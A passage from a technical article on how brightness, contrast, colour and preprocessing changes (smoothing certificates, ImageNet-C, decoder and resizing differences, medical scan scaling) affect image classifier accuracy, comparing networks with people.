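Smoothing is another way to get a certificate. The smoothed classifier labels many copies of a picture, each with a different random offset, and returns the most common label. Suppose the offsets follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and the winning label gets a share p of the votes. Adding a further offset c to the picture only moves the centre of that distribution. In the worst case, the winner's share falls to

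Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |c| / σ)

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given number. The share stays above one half as long as |c| is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With a σ of 20 grey levels and a share of 90%, the label is safe for any offset of up to 25.6 levels in either direction. This assumes that the software adds the offsets without clipping, since otherwise two offsets in a row are not equivalent to their sum.

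*TSS* (2020) develops smoothing methods for different kinds of image change and claims the first rigorous certificates of this type on the full-sized ImageNet task. Its certificates allow a 0.1% chance of error because the vote share is estimated from a sample. It reports certified robust accuracy, the fraction of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and whose labels provably stay the same within the range. Accuracy under any attack within that range can't be lower. The method provides this guarantee only for the smoothed classifier, not for an ordinary network.

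The bias-free ResNet-50 that Geng and colleagues trained has a certified accuracy of 73.82% on ImageNet for every gain above zero, and certifying it requires no sampling. This holds when the gain acts directly on the network's input without rounding or clipping, even if the gain is so small that a person would see only black.

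## How far accuracy falls when brightness and contrast change

A small change in brightness that was not chosen to fool an image classifier lowers its accuracy very little. Large changes can more than halve the number of images that some networks label correctly, but people would notice those changes at once. Most of the measurements come from networks designed between 2012 and 2018, so they are not a guide to the systems of 2026.

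### Changes of about ten grey levels

*Impact of Light and Shadow on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) measured the accuracy of six standard networks on 50,000 ImageNet photographs after their brightness was changed. The pixel values were multiplied by 24 factors between 0.5 and 2.9, and the results were clipped at 255. The smallest changes were factors of 0.9 and 1.1. ImageNet pixel values average about 115, so a factor of 1.1 adds about 11 levels on average, more in light areas and less in dark ones.

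ResNet-50 labelled 85.75% of the unchanged pictures correctly, 85.49% at a brightness factor of 0.9 and 85.28% at 1.1. None of the six networks lost more than 0.75 percentage points at either factor, and GoogLeNet did very slightly better on the darker pictures than on the originals.

Even this change is detectable. A factor of 1.1 turns a grey of 128 into 141 and raises its luminance by about 23%, well above the few per cent that people need to tell two adjoining patches apart. But the change is mild, and people can still recognise what the image shows. A change too small to see would presumably reduce these networks' accuracy even less on average.

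The share of labels that change can be larger than the fall in accuracy. If a brighter version turned 2% of the labels from right to wrong and 1.5% from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by half a point although 3.5% of the labels had changed. Labels could also change from one wrong class to another, which wouldn't affect accuracy. ResNet-50's loss of 0.47 points at a factor of 1.1 therefore means that at least 0.47% of the labels changed, and the true share could be several times higher.

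*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) measures how often small changes to a picture change a network's label for it. Its test set, ImageNet-P, covers ten kinds of change, including brightness. For most of them, each sequence starts with an ImageNet picture and has more than 30 frames, each a slightly altered version of the one before. The flip probability is the proportion of neighbouring pairs of frames that the network labels differently. When the picture gradually changed in size, a ResNet-18 had a flip probability of 15.6%, or between four and five changes of label in 30 frames. Unlike a change in brightness, a change in size moves edges, so we cannot assume the same figure for brightness. But the result shows that labels can be unstable under small changes that were not chosen to fool the network.

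Over tens of thousands of pictures, a visible brightness change of about 11 levels barely changed the accuracy of all six networks. This is evidence against the popular claim that an invisible change in brightness is enough to fool a neural network. An invisible change can still fool a network if the picture is already close to a decision boundary, and the VeriVis scans did not show that small offsets are always harmless.

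### From half to nearly three times the pixel values

The larger factors cost much more. These are some of the accuracies that Hu and colleagues report, in per cent:

| Factor | ResNet-50 | VGG19 | GoogLeNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79.99 | 76.14 | 72.24 | 58.34 |
| 0.9 | 85.49 | 82.00 | 76.01 | 70.86 |
| 1 | 85.75 | 82.52 | 75.85 | 71.61 |
| 1.1 | 85.28 | 82.03 | 75.60 | 70.97 |
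| 1.5 | 80.57 | 76.19 | 72.78 | 63.49 |
| 2 | 71.64 | 65.62 | 66.45 | 48.60 |
| 2.9 | 53.92 | 45.39 | 53.00 | 28.52 |

Halving the pixel values lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 5.8 points, and raising them by half lowered it by 5.2. The similarity is consistent with standardisation, which turns the two changes into input offsets of equal size and opposite sign. It could be partly a coincidence, though, because halving also weakens the contrast, while multiplying by 1.5 strengthens it and clips every value that was above 170.

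Doubling the pixel values lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 14.1 points. It also doubles the offset and turns every value of 128 or more into 255, which erases the differences between those values. At a factor of 2.9, every value above 87 becomes 255. Hu and colleagues write that the visual information in the pictures barely changes, but they did not test people. Their statement is reasonable for factors near 1 but doubtful for the largest ones, where a pale object on a pale background could vanish.

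A network's accuracy on unchanged pictures poorly predicted how much accuracy it would lose. GoogLeNet was almost ten points less accurate than ResNet-50 on unchanged pictures, but less than one point less accurate at a factor of 2.9.

ResNet-50's accuracy of 85.75% on unchanged pictures is suspiciously high. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured an error rate of 23.9% for this network on the standard ImageNet test pictures, or 76.1% accuracy. Many of the 50,000 photographs therefore probably came from the network's training set. Accuracy on new photographs would be lower at every factor, and the drops in accuracy might be different too.

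One stop of extra exposure doubles the light in a photograph, which multiplies the stored sRGB values by about 1.33 and adds a small offset. ResNet-50 lost 2.5 points of accuracy at a factor of 1.3 and 3.6 points at 1.4, so one stop of overexposure would probably lower its accuracy by 3 or 4 points. Doubling the stored values in the middle tones takes more than four times the light, or slightly over two stops.

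Darkening an image by multiplying its pixel values doesn't reproduce all the effects of a real camera. A camera may adjust its exposure and colour balance automatically, and a photograph taken in dim light contains more noise than a bright one darkened by software. Synthetic darkening may therefore understate how much real darkness reduces a network's accuracy.

### Offsets of 40 to 120 grey levels

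Sikar and Garcez tested true offsets, though on a network that steers a simulated car rather than a classifier. They added each whole number from −120 to 120 to the pixel values of recorded frames, with clipping, and compared the network's steering angles with those of the simulator's controller. At an offset of 80 the network could only just follow the controller, and at 120 it no longer did. Sikar and Garcez put the limit of safe operation somewhere between 40 and 80 levels for brightening, and about the same for darkening.

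An offset of 40 is easy to see but probably doesn't make the road in the frame harder to follow, though nobody measured this. The frames were recordings, so a wrong steering angle had no effect on the next frame. In a moving car, one error could lead to another, so the safe limit might be lower.

*Non-Uniform Illumination Attack for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks* (Jain, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) tests 12 fixed masks that add brightness to a picture, usually by different amounts in different places. One mask adds 100 levels in one corner and nothing in the opposite corner. Another adds between 40 and 60 levels everywhere, so it is almost a uniform offset of 50. The researchers multiplied each mask by weights from −2.2 to 2.2 and found that accuracy fell substantially for several common networks on three sets of photographs. Although they call the method an attack, the masks don't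 depend on the picture or the network, so the results measure the effect of changes fixed in advance. The changes are visible, and the strongest can clip large parts of a picture.

### How ImageNet-C changes brightness and contrast

The most widely used test of visible changes is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built from the ImageNet validation images. It has 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity. The levels are the same for every network, and networks should not be trained on the corruptions before the test.

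ImageNet-C brightens pictures but never darkens them. An adapted copy of its code in YAMLE, a machine-learning software package, converts each pixel to hue, saturation and value (the largest of the red, green and blue numbers, on a scale from 0 to 1). It then adds between 0.1 and 0.5 to the value, clips it at 1 and converts the pixel back. For a grey pixel, this adds the same amount to red, green and blue, between 25.5 and 127.5 levels before any clipping. A coloured pixel gains a different amount in each channel, because its hue and saturation have to stay the same. At the lowest severity, an orange pixel with the values 200, 100 and 50 gains 25.5 levels of red, 12.8 of green and 6.4 of blue.

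For contrast, the code computes the mean m of each colour channel in the picture and moves every pixel value towards it:

x' = m + a(x − m)

where a is the share of the contrast that remains, from 40% at the lowest severity to 5% at the highest. This is a gain of a together with an offset of (1 − a)m, so the average brightness stays the same.

The table shows what the two corruptions do to the difference between two greys with pixel values of 100 and 150.

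| Severity | Levels added by the brightness change | Remaining difference | Contrast kept | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| 2 | 51 | 50 | 30% | 15 |
| 3 | 76.5 | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| 4 | 102 | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| 5 | 127.5 | 27.5 | 5% | 2.5 |

The brightness change leaves this edge at full strength until the lighter grey clips, whereas the contrast change removes more than half of it at the very first step. Inside a network, the formula for the first layer gives the consequence. For a filter on one channel with weight sum S, bias b and original output z, the output after the contrast change is

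z' = az + (1 − a)(mS + b)

The term mS + b is the filter's response to a uniform picture at the average brightness. At the highest severity, the new output is 95% that response and 5% the response to the actual picture. A batch normalisation layer with stored statistics does not scale the actual picture's contribution back up, so later layers receive a much weaker signal than in training.

This is the main reason to expect contrast loss to hurt accuracy more than brightening at these settings. Networks are not necessarily more sensitive to contrast in general, because the two severity scales are not matched. For example, keeping 90% of the contrast would be a far milder change than adding 127.5 levels of brightness, the highest setting, which turns every grey of 128 or more white.

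### Scores for brightness and contrast

Some corruptions are harder than others for any network, so Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's error rates over a corruption's five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. They multiply the result by 100 and call it the corruption error.

| Network | Error on unchanged pictures | Corruption error, brightness | Corruption error, contrast |
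|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 69 | 78 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 68 | 80 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8% | 61 | 74 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 57 | 71 |

Each score gives a network's errors as a percentage of AlexNet's on the same corruption, though people often misread it as an error rate. ResNet-50's score of 57 for brightness means that it made 57% as many errors on brightened pictures as AlexNet did. Its average error rate on them can't have been more than 57%, and was at least 25% if AlexNet did no better on brightened pictures than on unchanged ones. The same reasoning gives a range of 31% to 71% for contrast. Because AlexNet's error count may differ between the two corruptions, ResNet-50's higher score for contrast, 71, does not by itself prove that it made more errors on low-contrast pictures than on brightened ones.

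From AlexNet to ResNet-50, errors fell by 45% on unchanged pictures, by 43% on brightened ones and by only 29% on those with low contrast. Performance on brightened pictures thus improved roughly in step with general accuracy, while progress on contrast was slower.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also compared how much accuracy each network lost. They subtracted its error on unchanged pictures from its error on corrupted ones, then divided the result by AlexNet's, so that AlexNet scores 100. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 scored 105.0. It lost slightly more accuracy than AlexNet, though it still made fewer errors in total. The researchers conclude that robustness hardly changed between the two networks.

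Training on more pictures reduced errors from contrast changes more than errors from brightness changes. Hendrycks (2021) reports scores for a ResNet-50 first trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection than the usual 1,000-class one. This extra training lowered the network's corruption error from 71 to 53 for contrast and from 57 to 53 for brightness. Its error on unchanged pictures fell only from 23.9% to 22.4%, so better general accuracy cannot explain the gain for contrast. Perhaps the larger collection contained more hazy or faded photographs, but the scores cannot confirm this.

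Both corruptions are visible at every severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe classifiers as decidedly worse than people at handling such pictures, but they did not measure people's accuracy on them. Their claim is reasonable to accept for mild brightening, but it needs an experiment for pictures with only 5% of their contrast left.

### People and networks at low contrast

Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, ran such an experiment with their own pictures. Each person looked at a small square for 300 milliseconds, a photograph for 200 milliseconds and then a noise pattern for 200 milliseconds. The noise limits further processing of the photograph in the brain. The person then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories, such as "dog", "truck" or "chair". The networks used 1,000 narrower ImageNet labels, so the researchers found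 the most probable label that belonged to any of the 16 categories and counted its category as the network's answer. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time.

The photographs were in greyscale, at contrasts of 100, 50, 30, 15, 10, 5, 3 and 1%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the formula was

x' = ax + (1 − a)/2

where a is the contrast as a fraction. It squeezes the pixel values around middle grey, and not around the picture's own mean as ImageNet-C does, so dark photographs get lighter and light ones get darker. At 1% contrast, an ordinary image file can store only four different grey levels, from 126 to 129.

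The table gives accuracies in per cent. The figures for 30% contrast come from the zero-noise condition of a separate noise experiment in the same study.

| | Full contrast | 30% contrast | 1% contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91 to 94 | 80.5 | about 6 |
| VGG-16 | 91 to 94 | 89.9 | 17.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 91 to 94 | 81.7 | about 6 |
| AlexNet | 84 | 70.0 | about 6 |

AlexNet and GoogLeNet lost accuracy faster than people did as contrast fell, but VGG-16 kept up with people and was more accurate than them at 3% and 1% contrast. Whether people tolerate low contrast better than a network therefore depends on the network, even among these three, which were all trained on ImageNet.

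People's 80.5% accuracy at 30% contrast is not directly comparable with their accuracy at full contrast. The 30% figure comes from the noise experiment, which mixed these noise-free pictures in random order with very noisy ones, and the researchers think such mixing lowers human accuracy. The networks' figures are comparable because a network's answer to one picture does not depend on the pictures before it. AlexNet's accuracy fell by about 14 points at 30% contrast, where most objects are still easy to make out.

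Only five people took part in the original contrast experiment, and one of them was also an author of the paper. After the researchers found that JPEG compression had damaged the low-contrast pictures, three of the five repeated the test with PNG files, which avoid this damage. The contrast results in the table come from those three. Switching to PNG raised average accuracy across the eight contrasts by 8.8 percentage points for VGG-16 and 2.7 for people.

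Compression may also cause some of the errors in ImageNet-C's contrast test, because Hendrycks and Dietterich stored its pictures as lightly compressed JPEG files. A compression fault too faint to notice in a normal photograph is large compared with an edge of 2.5 grey levels.

As contrast fell, the networks also increasingly concentrated their answers in a few categories, while people still spread theirs fairly evenly over all 16. The first-layer formula predicts roughly this, as it did for pictures darkened almost to black. People were told to guess when they couldn't make out an object, and they presumably varied their guesses.

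Noise reduced the networks' accuracy much more than low contrast did. When the researchers added random values of up to ±0.1 to each pixel of the 30%-contrast pictures, VGG-16's accuracy fell from 89.9% to 44.0%, while people's fell only from 80.5% to 75.1%. A photograph taken in poor light has both low contrast and noise, so VGG-16's good result on clean low-contrast pictures is weak evidence of how it would do at night.

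*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018), a larger study by many of the same researchers, used the same task with GoogLeNet and two deeper networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. Five or six people took part in most of its 12 experiments. People were only slightly more robust than the networks to low contrast, but their lead was larger for noise, blur and rotated pictures. Contrast produces one of the smallest gaps between people and networks of all the changes on which they have been compared.

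### Pictures under a coloured overlay

*Seeing eye-to-eye* (van Dyck and Gruber, 2020) reports a much wider gap between people and networks on photographs of seven kinds of primate with a strong red, green or blue tint. The tint reduced people's accuracy by 8.09 percentage points and the networks' accuracy by 39.68. The tint is obvious, however, and because it alters the three colour channels differently, the result concerns colour more than brightness.

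The 65 participants, 63 of whom were included in the analysis, first learned the seven categories from 15 photographs per category. They then labelled 21 normal photographs with feedback and 84 altered ones without it, taking as long as they liked. The researchers retrained the final layers of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 on the same 105 learning photographs and gave the networks the same tests.

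Only 21 of the altered photographs had the colour overlay, and the others had a swirling distortion of shape. The percentages for the networks thus stand for very few pictures:

| | Correct on 21 normal photographs | Correct on 21 tinted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 16 | 8 |
| GoogLeNet | 17 | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 16 | 5 |

The normal and tinted photographs were different pictures, so some of the difference in accuracy may come from one set being harder to recognize. The networks' loss was not statistically significant (p = 0.109), but with only three networks, the test van Dyck and Gruber used could not have given a significant result even if every network had failed completely. The gap between 8 and 40 points is large enough to take seriously, but it is a rough estimate from three old networks that had seen 15 examples of each animal.

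Without the retraining, the networks sometimes labelled green-tinted primates as "cucumber". They had evidently learned to use colour to identify objects. But a lack of colour information probably does not explain the whole loss. When Geirhos and colleagues converted photographs to greyscale, accuracy fell by 3.8 points for VGG-16, 2.9 for GoogLeNet and 7.7 for AlexNet, compared with an average of 1.9 for three people. Misleading colour seems to have done more harm than missing colour, although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

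### Scores of newer networks

Later networks make far fewer errors on ImageNet-C. A leaderboard, *Domain Generalization on ImageNet-C*, lists an average corruption error of 28.2 for DINOv2, a large vision encoder from 2023, against the 76.7 that Hendrycks and Dietterich measured for ResNet-50. Two other networks, from 2022, scored 30.8 and 31.4. An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers that other software can use, and in this test only a simple linear classifier on top of DINOv2 learned the ImageNet classes. DINOv2 had also trained on pictures beyond ImageNet, so its design alone can't explain its lower error.

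The average covers all 15 corruptions, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining errors come from brightness or contrast. ResNet-50 had its lowest error score on brightness, and if the same is true of DINOv2, brightening now causes it little trouble, but this is an inference from an older network. DINOv2 is already three years old, and a classifier's score does not carry over to multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures in words. The losses measured on AlexNet, VGG and ResNet-50 are therefore not error rates for any of these later systems.

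## When the picture looks identical but the network receives different numbers

ImageNet-C and similar tests alter the pictures, so anyone who opens the files can see the difference. An input-only change happens later, in the software that turns a file into the network's input, so the picture on the screen stays the same. One common mistake of this kind can lower a network's accuracy by about 20 percentage points, a larger drop than ResNet-50 had when Hu and colleagues doubled the pixel values of photographs.

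### The wrong scale

Networks differ in the range of numbers they were trained on. *ML-EXRAY* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) gives examples from Keras, a popular neural-network library. The Keras version of MobileNet takes values from −1 to 1, while its version of DenseNet takes values from 0 to 1. A program that mixes up the two ranges still runs without an error message.

Suppose a network trained on values from −1 to 1 receives values from 0 to 1. If x is the correct input, the network instead receives

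x' = 0.5x + 0.5

which is a gain of 0.5 and an offset of a quarter of the full range. White stays at 1, but black moves from −1 to 0, which stood for a medium grey during training. On the scale from 0 to 255, this amounts to replacing every pixel value x with 0.5x + 127.5. A photograph with a mean of 115 reaches the network as if its mean were 185, and an edge between 50 and 90 shrinks to one between 152.5 and 172.5. Each first-layer filter then produces the average of two outputs, its normal one and the one it would give for a plain white picture.

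Shown as a picture, this input would look like a pale, hazy version of the photograph, and people could still recognise most objects in it. Qiu and colleagues describe it as washed-out and point out that the mistake is hard to catch because the network still recognises many things. By contrast, dividing the pixel values by 255 twice produces an almost black input, and a developer would probably notice the failure on the first few pictures.

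The opposite mistake is to give values from −1 to 1 to a network trained on values from 0 to 1. Each pixel value x that the network expects becomes 2x − 1, which doubles the contrast and turns everything darker than medium grey into negative values, which the network never received in training.

To measure the damage, Qiu and colleagues ran several well-known classifiers on Android phones and introduced one mistake at a time into otherwise correct software. They used ImageNet pictures loaded from the phone's storage instead of images from its camera.

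| Mistake | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Different resizing method | 1 to 3 |
| Red and blue channels swapped | 7 to 19 |
| Wrong scale | up to 20 |
| Picture turned by 90 degrees | 21 to 39 |

All four changes here affect only the network's input, since the stored picture stays the same. Only the wrong scale consists of a gain and an offset. Rotating the picture does the most harm even though it leaves the histogram unchanged, so the size of a change in pixel statistics doesn't predict the size of the loss. The 20-point figure is the maximum across networks, not a typical value.

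The same mistakes did less damage in object detection, where a network must find and outline objects as well as name them. The wrong scale or swapped channels lowered mean average precision, the usual score for that task, by up to 4 points.

ML-EXray, the debugging tool the paper introduces, looks for such faults by recording the numbers at each step in the phone app and comparing them with those from a correct reference program that processes the same pictures. If the numbers already differ at the network's input, the fault lies in how the app prepared the picture. To check for swapped colours, the tool exchanges red and blue in the app's numbers and tests whether they now match the reference.

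### Swapped colour channels

OpenCV returns the three colour channels in the order blue, green, red, for historical reasons, while PyTorch and TensorFlow, another widely used neural-network library, use red, green, blue. A developer who loads pictures with OpenCV and passes them straight to a PyTorch network therefore swaps red and blue. Dakkak, Li and colleagues (2020), in *MLModelScope*, measured the cost on the whole ImageNet validation set, in per cent:

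| Network | Correct order | Red and blue swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 78.41 | 67.44 |
| MobileNet | 73.27 | 59.22 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.38 | 63.21 |
| VGG16 | 73.23 | 59.17 |
| VGG19 | 74.15 | 60.41 |

A second version of ResNet-50 lost 13.8 points. Swapping the red and blue values applies the same rule to every pixel, but no single gain and offset can describe the change. Grey pixels stay the same because their red and blue values are equal. An orange pixel with the values 200, 100 and 50 becomes a blue one with 50, 100 and 200, and a yellow lemon turns turquoise. The swap would be obvious in any colourful photograph shown on a screen.

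Dakkak and colleagues expect the swap to cause errors only for objects that people identify by colour. The results partly fit this expectation, since the networks still labelled at least 80% as many pictures correctly as before. But accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, which is a large drop, and the experiment does not separate the results for objects identified by colour, such as lemons, from those for objects whose colour should be irrelevant, such as cars.

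### From a JPEG file to the network's input

The wrong scale and swapped channels are mistakes, but even software that works correctly can produce slightly different numbers from the same JPEG file, because the file does not store pixel values and the software has to calculate them. The file stores how much of each of 64 wave patterns is present in each block of 8 by 8 points, separately for a brightness signal and two colour signals. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) lists the steps that turn these amounts back into a picture. A program unpacks them, multiplies them back to their original scale, adds up the wave patterns and converts the three signals to red, green and blue. It then resizes and crops the picture for the network.

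Adding up the patterns is called the inverse cosine transform. For a block of N by N points, the value at position (m, n) is

f(m, n) = Σₖ Σₗ α(k) α(l) F(k, l) cos((2m + 1)πk / 2N) cos((2n + 1)πl / 2N)

where F(k, l) is the amount of pattern (k, l), k and l run from 0 to N − 1, and α is √(1/N) at 0 and √(2/N) otherwise. The pattern with k = l = 0 is flat, so an error in its amount would add an offset to the whole block. Every other pattern sums to zero over the block. With exact arithmetic, all programs would get the same result, but many use a faster approximate method, and its rounding errors vary from pixel to pixel. Dakkak, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Frustrated with Replicating Claims of a Shared Model?*, note that TensorFlow may use a fast or an accurate version depending on the computer it runs on. The same code can therefore produce different pixel values on two machines.

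The colour conversion also involves rounding. *SysNoise* (2023) gives the formulas for a version that comes from television and is common in video hardware. The brightness signal is

Y = round(0.257R + 0.504G + 0.098B) + 16

and similar sums give the two colour signals. If a program converts the orange pixel 200, 100, 50 to these signals and back, it gets 200, 101, 50. The greys 3 and 4 both come back as 3, because Y has only 220 levels for 256 greys. Such errors of one level are local and irregular. People almost certainly could not detect them in a photograph, even if they saw the network's input on a screen, though none of these studies tested this.

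A cruder mistake in the same step would change the whole picture uniformly. The three weights sum to about 0.859, so a grey pixel with value x has Y = 0.859x + 16. If a program used Y as an ordinary grey level without converting it back to the full range, black would become 16 and white 235. The network would receive a picture with 14% less contrast and slightly lighter shadows.

To save space, many devices also store the colour signals only once for every square of 2 by 2 pixels. Programs must then fill in the missing values, and their results can differ where colours meet. When Dakkak and colleagues decoded one photograph with OpenCV and with Pillow, another common image library, the two versions differed at the edges of objects.

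Resizing produces the largest of these local differences. To resize a picture, a program estimates values at points between the original pixels. Halfway between pixels of 50 and 200, bilinear interpolation gives their average, 125, while the nearest-neighbour method copies one of them. Where neighbouring pixels are equal, every method returns that same value, because each takes a weighted average with weights that sum to 1. Resizing therefore adds no overall offset or gain, and the methods differ only where neighbouring pixels differ.

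Image libraries can produce different results even when their resizing methods have the same name. Wang and colleagues made an artificial black-and-white picture of 6 by 6 pixels and halved its size with the nearest-neighbour method. Pillow returned a completely black picture and OpenCV a completely white one, because they round positions differently and so picked different pixels. Photographs contain few patterns of this kind, but the example contradicts the paper's statement that such differences change a value by at most one level.

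Dakkak and colleagues also swapped the order of two other steps, converting pixel values from whole numbers to decimals and standardising them. This changed accuracy by at most 0.02 points in their measurements, although they warn that the order can matter a great deal.

### The losses measured in SysNoise

*SysNoise* reports the broadest comparison of these steps. The researchers trained 26 ImageNet classifiers with pictures prepared by DALI, a library from the chip company Nvidia, and then tested them with one step done differently. They tried three other decoders, 11 resizing methods from Pillow and OpenCV, and a conversion to the television signals and back on Huawei's software. These are some of the losses, in percentage points:

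| Network | Accuracy with DALI | Other decoder (average) | Other resizing (average) | Other resizing (worst) | Colour conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet | 63.40% | 0.41 | 4.02 | 9.31 | 0.20 |
| MobileNetV2, half width | 64.94% | 1.98 | 2.04 | 3.14 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.96% | 1.02 | 1.01 | 2.05 | 0.13 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.39% | 0.98 | 0.75 | 1.69 | 0.09 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.43% | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
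| ViT-Base | 84.63% | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Swin-Base | 83.54% | 0.11 | 0.21 | 1.27 | 0.97 |

Most losses were around one point or less. The main exception was MCUNet, a tiny network designed for microcontrollers, which lost over nine points with the worst resizing method. Within a family of networks, larger ones usually lost less. With colour conversion, the convolutional networks lost at most 0.26 points, while the transformers, such as ViT and Swin, lost between 0.46 and 1.21. *SysNoise* does not explain why the transformers lost more. The pixel errors can't all be overall shifts in brightness, because pictures of the pixel differences show irregular specks after decoding and thin lines along edges after resizing or colour conversion.

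The accuracy losses attributed to decoders may include an effect of resizing. For the half-width MobileNetV2, Wang and colleagues report accuracies of 62.94% with OpenCV, 62.96% with Pillow, 62.98% with a third decoder, FFmpeg, and 64.94% with DALI. The DALI figure is the same as in *SysNoise*, where DALI also resized the pictures. The other three decoders were used with Pillow's resizing, so the two-point drop could come mostly from the change of resizing method. The choice among those three made almost no difference in this test. In another experiment, however, a ResNet-50 trained with Pillow lost 1.1 points when FFmpeg decoded the test pictures, and Wang and colleagues do not say why.

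With all the changes combined, ResNet-50 lost 3.95 points and MCUNet 9.97. But those totals include the effects of changes inside the network, such as less precise arithmetic, so they overstate the effect of changes to the input.

Methods developed for visible corruptions gave little protection. Several kinds of augmentation (training on altered copies of the pictures) helped with some processing steps but made the effects of others worse. TENT, which adjusts a network during testing to make its predictions more confident, increased ResNet-50's accuracy drop from decoder changes from 0.98 to 4.81 points. *SysNoise* measures both drops from the same starting accuracy, so some of the increase may come from TENT itself, which might have lowered accuracy on unchanged inputs too.

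### Medical images

A careful developer can find the correct scale for photographs. Medical scans are harder because the greys on the screen depend only loosely on the numbers in the file.

Computed tomography (CT) measures how strongly each point in the body absorbs X-rays. The results are in Hounsfield units, on a scale where water is 0 and air is −1000. A scan can contain about 4,000 different values, far more than the 256 greys of an ordinary screen, so radiologists view a limited range, called a window, and adjust it as they work. A common window for soft tissue runs from −160 to 240. The viewing program turns a value h into the grey level

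255 (h + 160) / 400

and clips the result at 0 and 255. Two tissues with the values 40 and 60 then differ by about 13 grey levels. In a window for the lungs, from −1350 to 150, they differ by only 3.4.

Adjusting the display window applies a gain and an offset to the picture on the screen. The radiologist sees a large change, while a network that reads the file still receives the same numbers.

A CT scan can look right on screen while the network receives the wrong numbers. Many CT files store whole numbers, and software has to add a constant, often −1024, to convert them to Hounsfield units. A viewing program does this automatically. If the program that prepares the network's input skips this step, every value is 1,024 units too high. After the soft-tissue window is applied, the air around the patient would be medium grey and all soft tissue would be clipped to white, removing nearly everything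 a network could use.

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) has no counterpart to the Hounsfield unit. The numbers in an ordinary MRI scan depend on the scanner, its settings and the coil that picks up the signal, so the same tissue might have a value of 300 in one scan and 900 in another. People rarely notice, because the viewing program usually chooses a window to suit each scan. With a window from p to q, a value v appears as the grey level

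255 (v − p) / (q − p)

Suppose a screen shows one scan with a window from p to q, so a pixel value v inside the window has brightness (v − p)/(q − p). A second scan has the value av + c wherever the first has v, and its window runs from ap + c to aq + c. The two scans look identical on the screen because c cancels in both subtractions and a cancels in the division. A network that standardises its input with fixed constants does not cancel a and c, so the numbers it receives from the two scans differ by a gain and an offset.

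*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) calls the general problem acquisition shift. It occurs when P(X | Z), the probability of an image X given the patient's true anatomy Z, differs between the training data and the data the network receives later. Differences in scanner, resolution, contrast or scanning protocol can cause it. In a population shift, the patients themselves differ, for example in age, and P(Z) changes.

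Covariate shift requires the correct label for each input to stay the same, but acquisition shift can change it. If 600 is the typical value of one tissue on the first scanner and of another tissue on the second, the same set of numbers could come from two different anatomies and need two different labels. To label both correctly, a network would need either the scanner's identity or a way to infer the scale from the rest of the scan.

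Castro and colleagues give the example of a network trained to detect prostate cancer on high-resolution scans from a 3-tesla MRI scanner, mostly of younger men, and then used in hospitals with ordinary 1.5-tesla scanners. The images differ in quality as well as scale, and a radiologist could see some of that difference, so this acquisition shift is not input-only. The patients also differ, and the network may have learned to treat image quality as a sign of cancer risk. An acquisition shift can also arise with a single scanner if researchers remove noisy or low-contrast scans from the training data and the hospital later has to use such scans.

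Castro and colleagues analyse these cases in theory and do not measure how much a change of scale reduces accuracy. The reduction could vary widely between networks, as it did when Geng and colleagues scaled down the inputs of networks trained on photographs.

### Whether these are only software faults

If a program supplies the right numbers, the lost accuracy comes back. Most of these errors can therefore be dismissed as ordinary bugs when comparing neural networks with people, who never saw the washed-out version.

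The loss also depends on the network. The wrong scale multiplies each pixel value by 0.5 and adds 0.5, which causes errors only if the network relies on absolute pixel values. The bug would have no effect on a network that first normalised each picture by that picture's mean and standard deviation.

Retraining offers further evidence that the network's training is part of the cause. Wang and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on pictures resized with Pillow's bilinear method and another on pictures resized with OpenCV's nearest-neighbour method. On nearest-neighbour test pictures, the first network was right 72.1% of the time and the second 76.1%. The pictures evidently still contained enough information to recognise the objects, and the first network had learned to rely on details that nearest-neighbour resizing changes. A third network, trained on a random mixture of six resizing methods,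 scored between 75.8% and 76.4% with each method.

That experiment also shows the limits of the explanation based on absolute pixel values. Resizing changes fine detail at edges but leaves flat areas unchanged, so a network unaffected by any offset or gain could still lose accuracy when the resizing method changes.

Two decoders can both be correct and still round differently, and *SysNoise* argues that such differences are unavoidable when a company runs one network on many kinds of hardware. The worst mistakes are easier to prevent. The designers of EfficientDet, an object detector, built the picture preparation steps into the network file, so app developers have less to get wrong. MLModelScope uses a short text file that lists every step in order, and colleagues of Dakkak's team usually needed less than ten minutes to write one and deploy their network. Such a file can record that a network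 takes values from −1 to 1, but it can't make two MRI scanners use the same unit.

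## When a network has learned to rely on image properties people cannot see

A network can respond to brightness because training never penalised the response, as with first-layer filters whose weights do not sum to zero. It can also respond to brightness, or to faint traces of JPEG compression, because that property helped it predict the labels of its training pictures. Training on a wider range of brightness does not remove this second kind of dependence as long as brightness still predicts the label.

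### Two explanations and what they predict

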